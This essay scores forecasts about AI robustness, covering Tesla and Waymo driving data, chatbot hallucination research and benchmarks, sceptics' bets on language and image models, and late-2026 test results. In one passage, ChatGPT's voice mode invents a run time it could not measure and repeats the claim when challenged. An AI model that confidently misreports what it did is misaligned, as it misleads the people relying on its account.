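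Another obstacle was hardware, which more driving data can't fix. Under the 2016 plan, all Tesla cars would eventually have the hardware for full self-driving. Ten years later, Musk told shareholders that a fault in an older computer chip had cut its memory bandwidth to an eighth of its successor's. About 4 million cars have that chip, according to *Self-driving & robotaxis*, a news digest from AIAIAI.FYI.

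| Part | Forecast | Due | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input target | 6 billion miles (2016) | No date | Passed by about October 2025, or earlier with Autopilot miles | Met |
| Input target | 10 billion miles (2026) | No date | Passed in May 2026 | Met |
| General robustness | Worldwide approval after roughly 6 billion miles (2016) | At that total | Musk was still waiting for China and the European Union in December 2026 | Missed |
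| General robustness | Ten times safer than human driving (2016) | No date | Too little unsupervised driving to tell | Not yet due |
| General robustness | Safe unsupervised driving after roughly 10 billion miles (2026) | At that total | Driverless taxis in some cities, while customers' cars still needed supervision | Too vague to score |

Musk named no particular mistake that the miles would remove, so his forecast can't be scored under named failures. The defence that he only called the miles necessary, and never promised they would be enough, is weak. If a builder estimates that a roof needs 6,000 tiles and has no roof after laying 16,000, the estimate was wrong. At the late-April rate of 29 million miles a day, the FSD total would have reached about 16 billion by December 2026. The defence works better for the 2026 forecast, because Musk did not say how safe the cars would be or whether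 a few cities would count.

### Waymo's smaller total

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, had driven far less than Tesla's customers but could do more. Waymo (2026) reports 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel through June 2026, a distance Tesla's customers covered in a little over nine days. In the five metropolitan areas Waymo analysed, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death, than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

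These are the company's own figures. They are based on hundreds of injuries that human drivers would have caused, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. They are much weaker evidence about deaths alone, because at the rate in Musk's plan, human drivers would have had only about three deaths in 270 million miles.

The contrast with Tesla is good evidence that the quantity of driving data did not decide which company reached driverless service first. It is weaker evidence about what did decide it, because the companies differ in many ways. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) credits several of these differences. Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. Waymo's cars also carry detailed maps of the streets they serve. A separate program checks every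 planned movement against traffic law and the limits of physics, and can block it.

The article also argues that there is no substitute for miles without a driver, because people who supervise a car handle odd situations without noticing, which hides some of the problems a driverless car will meet. This is plausible and fits the difference between training data and evidence, but a company with few supervised miles would also want customers to believe it. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, similarly said that better AI alone would not make driverless cars safe.

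Waymo still relies on data. It runs tens of billions of simulated miles, with traffic that reacts to its software, because nobody can find every rare case on the road. It also says its models benefit from the same scaling laws as language models. But its task was easier than Tesla's, because its taxis stay in areas it has mapped and tested, while Tesla wants its software to work on almost any road.

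Even so, Waymo's cars kept failing in ways that a careful human driver would not. In Atlanta and Austin they drove past stopped school buses with red lights flashing and stop arms out. The company said it had finished installing a correction by 17 November 2025. A year later the American road safety regulator began to examine whether the correction had worked because, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query...*, most of the reported incidents had happened after that date. Waymo's fleet also drove much further after the correction, so the rate per mile may have fallen, but the same failure still recurred.

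Waymo issued two more recalls in November 2026, covering all 4,488 of its cars. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that some cars had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand. California had barred the cars from its freeways days earlier, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. In August, Waymo had given an officer's hand signals at a collision scene as its example of an unusual situation that its newest models help the car understand.

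### When would chatbots stop making things up?

Language models sometimes produce false statements that sound plausible and confident, which researchers call hallucinations. In June 2023, a professor in Delhi asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, about them. The professor was using AI to invent recipes, where a single made-up ingredient can ruin a meal. Altman expected the problem to be in "a much, much better place" in a year and a half or two years, and said "we won't still talk about these" by then (O'Brien, *Tech experts are starting to doubt...*, 2023).

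That same month Mustafa Suleyman, who ran the chatbot company Inflection AI, wrote on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz reports in *AI gets accurate* that Gary Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against him and that, according to Marcus, Suleyman then defined "largely eliminated" as being wrong up to 20% of the time, a looser standard than most readers would have assumed. A former Google researcher made a similar forecast in Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024), though a problem can be solvable without anyone having solved it.

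None of these forecasts set a target for inputs, such as the amount of training data. They relied on general improvements in models and covered every question a user might ask, so they count as claims of general robustness to one kind of error.

### Why a model guesses

OpenAI was still discussing hallucinations in September 2025. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued that hallucinations have two ordinary causes, one in each stage of training.

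In the first stage, a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into true and false. Anyone can turn a language model into a sorter by calling a statement true if the model gives it a high enough probability. If the sorter makes many mistakes, the model must also write many false statements. They proved that, apart from small corrections,

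rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes.

A model can easily tell true statements from false ones when the truth follows a pattern, as in spelling. It can't work out a birthday it has never seen, because birthdays follow no pattern. To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use the Good–Turing method, which also gave the rate of new five-word sequences for Och's translation model. If 20% of the birthday facts appear only once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

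More training text helps a language model learn Einstein's birthday, which appears on many pages. But new pages also mention new people, many of them only once, so the share of rare facts may not fall very fast. This is a good reason to expect scale to eliminate spelling and grammar errors long before errors about obscure people.

In the second stage, companies train the model to give useful answers and measure it on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has about one chance in 365 of scoring if it guesses and none if it admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this all-or-nothing scoring. The tenth gave at most partial credit for admitting ignorance.

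Their remedy is to state a confidence level t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, so the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

The mathematical part of the argument is strong, but it applies only to models that have been through just the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a program with a list of answers and a calculator that otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Their claim that benchmarks encourage models to keep guessing is less certain, because a company can penalise wrong answers in its own training whatever the public tests reward.

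Missing facts don't explain every such error either. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three each time, even though the question contained all the information it needed. A related model, trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and counted one D, which is correct.

### How often were the models wrong?

SimpleQA tests models on short factual questions that each have one right answer. For *Introducing SimpleQA*, OpenAI ran its models without web access, so the test measured what they had learned in training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, gives results for two small models released a few months apart.

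| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model made about a third as many errors as o4-mini and got slightly fewer questions right. It made fewer errors because it declined to answer much more often, not because it had learned more facts. When it did answer, it was still wrong 54% of the time, compared with 76% for o4-mini. OpenAI argues that a model doesn't need to be large to decline questions appropriately. A small model with no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while one with a little Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer would be.

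Web search changes the error rates because a model can look up facts missing from its memory. In its August 2025 technical report on GPT-5, OpenAI examined answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT users, with search switched on. About 5% of the full reasoning model's answers contained a major factual error, compared with 22% for its predecessor, o3. These rates aren't directly comparable with the SimpleQA ones because the questions and the models were both different.

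| Part | Forecast | Due | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General robustness | Suleyman in 2023: "largely eliminated" | 2025 | Errors in about 5% of answers on one OpenAI test and 26% on another | Too vague to score |
| General robustness | Altman in 2023: "a much, much better place" | December 2024 to June 2025 | Models improved, but he had named no measure | Too vague to score |
| General robustness | Altman in 2023: "we won't still talk about these" | December 2024 to June 2025 | OpenAI called hallucinations a fundamental challenge in September 2025 | Missed |
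| Named failure | Altman in 2026: the voice-mode timer | About April 2027 | | Not yet due |

Whether Suleyman's forecast of 20% came true depends on who chose the questions, even though the figure sounds exact. Altman was a little unlucky with his dates, since GPT-5 arrived two months after his deadline. An earlier release would not have made the stronger half of his forecast true, because people were still talking about hallucinations in 2026. Thirumalai, for example, gave them as a reason not to let a single large model drive a car.

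The timer in the last row is the only specific mistake in either group of forecasts. A man asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a one-mile run and stopped it after a few seconds. It reported a time of more than ten minutes and repeated the claim when he objected. According to CleanTechnica's *AI Keeps Claiming To Know Stuff It Doesn't* (2026), Altman called it a "known issue" and said that a fix would take "maybe another year". More training text would be unlikely to help, because it wouldn't show how long this man had been running. The model needs access to a clock, or it needs to say that it doesn't have one.

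## How did the predictions that more data would not be enough fare?

Sceptics have argued since 1960 that some mistakes would persist no matter how much data programs had. The voice-mode timer mistake is probably one of these. Several sceptics named a sentence, a test or a picture that they said future programs would get wrong, so their forecasts are at least as easy to check as the optimists'.

### The box in the pen

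In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) recalled that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. By the end of 1958, the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time researchers and spent about $3 million a year. Some of these researchers expected fully automatic, high-quality translation in the near future. Bar-Hillel thought they would never achieve it, taking "high quality" to mean as good as the work of an average qualified translator. He gave his reasons in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*.

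In Bar-Hillel's example, Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and any reader knows at once that this one is the enclosure. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work this out.

Other researchers had hoped that context would be enough. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field, suggested determining a word's meaning from the N words on either side of it, with N large enough. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who know that toy boxes are larger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. The story doesn't mention these sizes, and a longer story probably wouldn't either. Associations between words could not replace this knowledge, since a program that linked "pen"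 with ink would translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but get "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues asked why nobody could simply give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that this would require a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". In a sense, people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and in 1960 nobody had a serious plan for a machine that would do the same. Cyc was a later attempt to build both the encyclopedia and the means of inference.

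Bar-Hillel was also confident that failures would be easy to find. A Georgetown University group claimed that its program could translate Russian chemistry texts automatically and well. He wrote that, within a week of learning how the program worked, anyone who took the trouble could find a chemical sentence it would get wrong. Masterman (1959), replying to his argument about the pen sentence, wrote that Bar-Hillel could clearly construct many more like it, so researchers should extract what the sentences had in common and deal with that.

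Current language models translate the story correctly, so the forecast about the pen was wrong. The sentence and its explanation may have been in their training data, because linguists have quoted it for decades, but the models also handle many less famous passages that depend on the same kind of knowledge. Bar-Hillel assumed that somebody would have to write the encyclopedia. He thought his colleagues had wasted much time gathering statistics about language, and he left out the possibility that a program might learn the relative sizes of boxes and pens from what people write about them.

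Bar-Hillel's more careful claim in the main paper has held up better. He did not believe that machines unable to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would ever consistently produce high-quality translations. The systems that have come closest since then all learned from data. The more careful claim conflicts with his claim about imaginable programs, because an imaginable program might learn. Armstrong and colleagues recommend scoring the most reasonable version of a forecast, which here would be the one with the exception for learning, but Bar-Hillel made both claims.

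He was also right about some of the difficulties. He warned that a reader of smooth, grammatical machine translations might not notice the 5% of sentences that were wrong, and he preferred a rough draft that left doubtful words unresolved. He also described an "80% fallacy", the belief that a program that resolves most ambiguities is nearly finished. He expected the remaining 20% to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and resolving them took more than half a century for ordinary texts in the major languages.

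### Trophies and suitcases

Pronouns can be as ambiguous as "pen". In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed a test made of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The program has to say what is too big, which is obviously the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", the answer becomes the suitcase. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like these, which differ in only a word or two and contain a pronoun that refers to a different thing in each. It is named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who in 1972 gave the example of town councillors refusing demonstrators a permit because "they" either feared or advocated violence.

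The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that always picks the first noun, or the nearest one, gets about half the answers right, the same as guessing. Levesque and colleagues also excluded pairs that word associations could solve. In "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", for example, only the women can be pregnant, and a program could learn that by counting how often "women" and "pregnant" occur together.

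They described the remaining schemas as "Google-proof", meaning that access to a large collection of text would probably not help much. They argued that a program would have to figure out what was going on in the sentence to do better than guessing, and they thought the approach most likely to succeed was to write knowledge down explicitly and give the program procedures for reasoning with it, as Cyc's builders had done. But they wrote that if statistical methods worked better, "so be it".

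Programs that relied on hand-entered knowledge did badly at the only Winograd Schema Challenge competition, held in 2016. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that six programs attempted 60 pronoun problems and that the best, a neural network, got 58% right. Most of the others relied on explicit knowledge. Their builders had entered only the facts needed for the published examples, and on new examples the programs did no better than chance.

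Language models then solved the schemas quickly. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first better-than-chance result was 57.1%, in 2018. On a standard set of 273 questions, accuracy reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November, close to the roughly 95% that people score. Researchers replaced the pronoun with each candidate and used the model to calculate which of the two sentences was more probable. They improved the results by training the model further on similar puzzles. The model that scored 90.1% had this further training on WinoGrande, the crowd-written collection that Branwen chose for a forecast the following year.

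The claim that the schemas were Google-proof was wrong, because text had turned out to help a great deal. It is harder to say what the models had shown. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Ernest Davis by email that the test would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and leave the problem of understanding untouched. Hofstadter had once made the opposite error, predicting in 1979, according to Astral Codex Ten, that any program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to decide that chess was boring and that it would rather write poetry.

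Kocijan and colleagues, who include Gary Marcus and two of the test's three proposers, think Hofstadter was right in 2011. They conclude that a program can solve Winograd schemas without having common sense. Part of their evidence is that 37 of the 273 questions can be answered from simple associations after all. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A program can pick the roof because people talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees. But these questions explain little of the final score. A model that scored 90.1% answered 246 questions correctly. Even if it got all 37 of the easy ones right, it still answered 209 of the other 236 correctly, or 89%.

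Other evidence is stronger. A separate group of researchers found that accuracy dropped significantly when they tightened the scoring, removed remaining clues and allowed for knowledge that had leaked from the training text. Models that chose the right answer often failed to choose the right explanation for it. A few hundred sentences could also test only a small part of common sense, however well a model did on them.

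Hofstadter was mostly wrong to expect tricks that would work only for "this very narrow type of linguistic disambiguation problem". The models that solved the schemas were general models with some extra training, and larger models of the same kind could later translate, summarise and write programs. Whether they had solved the problem of understanding depends on what understanding is, and nobody had agreed on a measure of it other than the test itself.

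### Would a text-trained model know that objects move with tables?

In 2022, Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, predicted that no model trained on text would ever learn an even simpler fact, that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta.

LeCun objected to relying on text, not to data in general. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast that year, he argued that machines should learn as babies do, mostly by watching the world and predicting what comes next. He said a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours because years of watching have already taught the basic physics. When Fridman asked whether YouTube held enough raw material for a machine to learn what a cat knows, LeCun answered that the constraint was the lack of a good method for learning from video, not the amount of data.

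Current language models answer the question about the table correctly. By itself this is weak evidence against LeCun, because transcripts of his remarks, including the answer, are on the web, and later models may have been trained on them. A less familiar question is a better test. *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025), a Spanish-language paper, describes giving GPT-4 a puzzle in which someone drops an ice cube into a glass of water, puts the glass in a black box and carries the box to the living room. There they pour the contents of the glass onto the floor, put the glass back in the box and take the box to the kitchen. GPT-4 answered that the ice cube was on the living-room floor and would probably have melted in twenty minutes.

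To answer correctly, GPT-4 had to account for the cube moving with the glass, the glass moving with the box, and the point at which the cube stopped moving with the glass. According to the paper, a sceptic could still attribute the answer to superficial pattern recognition. A defender of LeCun could add that GPT-4 accepted images as input, so it may not have learned about objects from text alone.

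An experiment with the board game Othello avoids both objections, at least in a toy setting. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves, such as "C3" and "D4". They could then read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, although it had never seen a board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) collects similar findings about ordinary words. For example, models trained only on text arrange colour terms in much the same pattern as human colour perception.

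The same survey also reports failures that LeCun might have expected. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. A person who knows the cipher can decode either. Newer models that reason step by step do much better, though their accuracy still depends on how probable the answer is. Models have also correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to write one. So a model can learn a good deal from text about how objects behave, but may still apply what it knows unevenly.

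LeCun has kept to his broader position. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him in May 2025 saying that researchers would not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). According to Brown University (2026), he argued in April 2026 that systems need a "world model", which predicts what will happen if they take a given action, and that building one requires a new approach.

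His main argument for this compares quantities of information. In a later interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second. A four-year-old who has been awake and looking for nine or ten hours a day has therefore received about

20 million bytes × 50 million seconds = 10¹⁵ bytes.

LeCun put the text used to train a language model at 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read but is a fiftieth of his figure for what a child sees. This is a good reason to expect that vision contains things nobody writes down. It does not show how much of the difference matters, because most of what a child sees in one second is nearly the same as in the second before, while text is already a summary of what people found worth saying. He picked the table as an example of something he thought text left out,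 but models learned it anyway, which illustrates the problem with the argument.

### Retesting the prompts that GPT had failed

Gary Marcus tested language models by looking for mistakes, and in January 2020 he published simple prompts that GPT-2 had completed absurdly. When a prompt described putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. Given the start of a sentence about the effects of drinking hydrochloric acid by the bottle, it added a warning about getting sick of the taste. Marcus concluded that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

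In June 2022 Alexander, in *My Bet*, gave nine of those prompts to an improved version of GPT-3. It got five to seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. He then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed when Marcus tested it later in 2020. In one, someone with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. The original model had continued, "You are now dead." The improved version continued with the person taking a sip to see whether the grape juice had spoiled the taste. It scored 4.5 out of six, with the half mark for an answer in which a lawyer wears a bathing suit to court but realises that this isn't normally appropriate.

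Alexander also tried a similar question for each of Marcus's examples, in case OpenAI had corrected the originals by hand, and he found no sign that it had. The results are still fairly rough, because there were only 15 answers and he marked them himself. These models' output is also partly random, so prompts picked because a model failed them will usually look better on a second try, even with the same model. Running the old models again would have shown how large this effect was.

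He saw a cycle in these results. A critic lists trivial tasks that a new model fails and says they require real intelligence, a larger model soon does them, and the critic finds slightly harder ones. But he did not think this refuted Marcus, because someone could upgrade ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, to fix any particular complaint and it would still have no real intelligence.

Alexander and Marcus disagreed more deeply about where the improvement would stop. Alexander imagined a list of every reasoning problem one might give a person. If GPT-2 solved 20% of them and GPT-3 solved 40%, he asked, why shouldn't some later version solve them all? Marcus agreed that each model was better than the last, but thought the newer ones had only been trained on more examples of how people use words and still had no model of the world. Rising scores are consistent with both positions. The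 two differ over problems that nobody has listed yet, which the retest did not cover because it used old ones.

Alexander declined Marcus's bet on GPT-4, which was about new problems, because he expected errors too. Marcus had expected to find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to the model. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), he conceded that he had offered "a sucker bet". GPT-4 did make many such errors when it came out, but both men had predicted this, so the result could not support one's view over the other's.

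Marcus and Alexander came closer to disagreeing about whether human-level AI would require a paradigm shift. Marcus put the chance at 90% and Alexander at 60%, and Marcus accepted two of Alexander's forecasts as bets. He pointed to BIG-bench, a very large collection of tests by 442 researchers, on which some abilities improved with scale and others did not. He said he would post a video admitting he had been wrong if a much larger GPT, with no other additions, could read whole novels, watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters and say when to laugh.

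The condition for that promise has never been met, because companies added other methods as their models grew. It is also unclear who would win a bet about a paradigm shift. Marcus wanted to count as a shift any system in which a language model was only one component alongside a separate memory for facts, which would include many ordinary products today.

### Five pictures in three years

The image bet had much clearer terms. In 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 was bad at compositionality, or combining parts as a description specifies. Asked for a red sphere, a blue cube and a yellow pyramid, it would produce most of the shapes and colours but put the colours on the wrong shapes. Alexander wrote that he expected such problems "to go away with a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor replied that truly solving them seemed "AI-complete", or as hard as building human-level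 AI.

In June 2022 they bet $100 on five prompts:

- a library scene in stained glass, in which a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D image of an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

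On 1 June 2025, the best available model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail. Gwern Branwen, the author of *The Scaling Hypothesis*, would settle any dispute.

In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022), Alexander claimed victory after giving Google's Imagen three out of five. He had accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer because Imagen did not produce pictures of people. His readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, had his professional raters judge the pictures. They accepted only the one with the cat, finding that the object on the llama's tail looked more like a globe than a bell and that the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and left the bet open.

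| When | Best model tried | Prompts correct | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge's raters |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge's raters |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | About 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Branwen's agreement |

The scores come from Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025). Branwen was not neutral about scaling, but both sides had accepted him as judge, and Marcus did not dispute the result. Alexander's forecast of "a few months" did worse than his bet. Prediction market users were also too optimistic, giving a 62% chance that Chen would declare a win for 2023.

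Ten tries per prompt made the bet much easier to win than it sounds. If a model gets a single image right with probability p, the chance of at least one correct image in ten is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

If p is 0.1, this comes to 65%, and a model with a 65% chance on each of five prompts gets at least three right 77% of the time. So a model that got nine pictures out of ten wrong would probably have won. GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try, which was far better than the terms required.

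Alexander took the result as support for his view that matching shallow patterns gradually turns into matching deeper ones, and that people call it "real understanding" when the patterns are as deep as those a human can match. But he also reported that GPT-4o couldn't get one picture quite right. He had asked for a fox wearing lipstick and reading a newspaper with a particular headline, with a basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder holding a key in its mouth. He compared the model to a person who hears a long description once and can't keep all of it in mind, and expected models to handle such requests once they could draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt and go on.

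### Marcus's new pictures

Marcus replied the next day, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* (2025). He agreed that Alexander had won and that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2. He had stayed out of the bet in 2022 because he thought it was stupid. He argued that success on the five prompts did not show that image models had mastered compositionality, because the prompts had been public for three years and developers can produce extra training data for any specific problem they know about.

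He then asked GPT-4o for a picture of five characters lined up on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a bear with three heads, a doctor holding a wheelless bicycle, and a child with a donkey in its arms. All four of the model's attempts contained mistakes. In the first picture, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. GPT-4o also misread its own picture when he asked it to find the errors. Marcus wrote that he had found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour. He offered Alexander another bet, predicting that such failures would be just as easy to find at the end of 2027 because of "limitations inherent in LLMs".

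The new prompts are good evidence that GPT-4o was unreliable, but they don't show that it had merely memorised the old ones, because they were also harder. Each asked for more objects, most of which hardly ever appear in pictures, such as five-legged dogs. A model that draws each of five characters correctly 80% of the time will get all five right only about a third of the time. A fairer test of memorisation would change the details but keep the difficulty the same.

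One of Alexander's readers did something like this in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, using slightly altered versions of two prompts that Marcus had complained about in 2022. ChatGPT correctly drew a purple sphere on a red block on a blue block, and a horse riding a cowboy. It made many errors on a newer prompt about a woman writing with her left hand while her watch showed 3:20. The reader soon ran out of free images, so the test covered only a handful of pictures. They suggest that the improvement extended beyond the published prompts, but not to all of Marcus's newer ones.

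Marcus also wrote in those comments that his main claim in 2022 had been a different one, that "pure scaling of training data" would not solve hallucinations and reasoning, and that he thought this was still true. The image bet could not have tested that claim, because neither the prompts nor the terms specified how the winning model should be built.

| Forecast | Due | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
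| Bar-Hillel in 1960: no imaginable program could interpret "The box was in the pen" | Never | Current models interpret it correctly | Missed |
| Bar-Hillel in 1960: machines that can't learn will never consistently translate well | Never | The best systems all learn from data | Not yet due |
| Hofstadter in 2011: clever techniques would solve Winograd schemas but not understanding | No date | Models solved the schemas, but understanding has no agreed measure | Too vague to score |
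| Levesque and colleagues in 2012: a large collection of text would not help much | No date | A model trained on text scored 90.1% in 2019 | Missed |
| LeCun in 2022: no text-trained model would learn that objects move with tables | Never | Language models answer this and harder questions | Missed |
| LeCun in 2025: scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI | Never | | Not yet due |
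| Marcus in 2022: many reasoning failures in GPT-4 | GPT-4's release | GPT-4 made many, as Alexander had also expected | Met |
| Vitor in 2022: fewer than three of five image prompts | June 2025 | GPT-4o got all five | Missed |
| Alexander in 2022: such image problems would go away in a few months | About the end of 2022 | Outside raters still accepted only two of the five prompts in January 2024, and GPT-4o got all five in June 2025 | Met late |
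| Marcus in 2025: clear failures will still be easy to find | End of 2027 | | Not yet due |

The sceptics were wrong every time they predicted that models would never manage a particular sentence or picture, or would not manage it by a given date. Marcus did better by predicting only that there would be failures of some kind. That forecast is about general robustness, and it is the one optimists most need to refute. But the bet he offered in 2022 covered a single model that both sides expected to fail, and the one he proposed in 2025 lacked detailed terms. By contrast, the bet that Alexander won covered five prompts that anyone could read in advance.

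Marcus's forecast for 2027 has a rough standard, since by his own example finding half a dozen failures in under an hour would count as easy, but it doesn't limit how many prompts a tester may try. With a fast enough model, a tester might find six failures in under an hour after either ten prompts or a thousand, and those results would mean very different things. To settle the question, Marcus and Alexander would have to choose the model and the judge beforehand, have someone else write perhaps a hundred new prompts in secret, and agree on how many failures would decide it. They would also need to give the same prompts to human illustrators, who would also fail on some descriptions of a five-legged dog on a crowded stage.

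## How brittle are the leading models of late 2026?

Two public tests now come close to the one Marcus's proposed bet would need. SimpleBench consists of trick questions about everyday situations. Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, repeats very easy questions to check whether a model gets them right every time.

### The end of the human lead on SimpleBench

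SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and deliberately misleading wording. The team behind it wanted questions that need only a high-school education but that the best models get wrong. In an early version of the results, nine people averaged 83.7%, well ahead of all 13 models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 41.7%.

The best models passed the human average in the summer of 2026. Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on benchmark records, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable as the new leader in June with 81.9%, just below the nine people's average. Tabbit reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% by early September. Copes (2026), in *Gemini 4 Neon is a great model*, took the November scores from the leaderboard's data file.

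| When | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.4% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable | 81.9% |
| Early September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |
| 23 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 94.9% |
| | Average of nine people | 83.7% |
| | Best of the nine | 95.4% |

The SimpleBench team has edited its page to match. It crossed out "Still Surpasses" in its description of the test as one "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models", along with the statement that people outperformed every model.

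Claude Fable 5.2 gets about one question in 20 wrong, while the average person got one in six wrong. The human average comes from a very small sample of nine people, and according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, they answered only some of the questions. The true average could easily be a few points higher, but it would have to be 11 points higher for people to outscore the model.

The score is weaker evidence that unforeseen failures have become rare, because trick questions are now familiar and any company that wants a better score knows what to train for. Other leading models also do much worse. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, is 17th with 77.3%, which is below the human average. One reason may be that Astra wrote only 69 tokens per question on average, compared with 537 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Copes's figures. A model that answers a trick question quickly will often miss the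 trick. But writing more doesn't guarantee a better score. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon used 7,456 tokens per question and finished behind Gemini 4 Neon, which used 2,385.

### What Humanity's First Exam measures

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, argue that most benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide how often it falls short. They started from mistakes that users had posted on social media after new models came out. From these and other examples, they listed 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects or obeying an unusual instruction. They then wrote new questions for each ability, so no model could have seen them. One question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

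The finished exam tests 20 abilities with 544 prompts, in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Kelly and colleagues gave every prompt to 18 models six times, without web search or the ability to run code.

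They report two main scores. The single-try score, which they call pass@1, is the share of individual answers that are right. The every-time score, which they call family pass⁴, is much stricter. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, which makes 16 right answers with no mistakes. If p₁ to p₄ are a model's chances of answering the four prompts in a family correctly, then for that family

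single-try score = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) / 4

every-time score = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)⁴.

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try. Their every-time scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. All five solved every family at least once.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which does badly on SimpleBench, came first. For the three companies' flagship models, the two tests give exactly opposite rankings.

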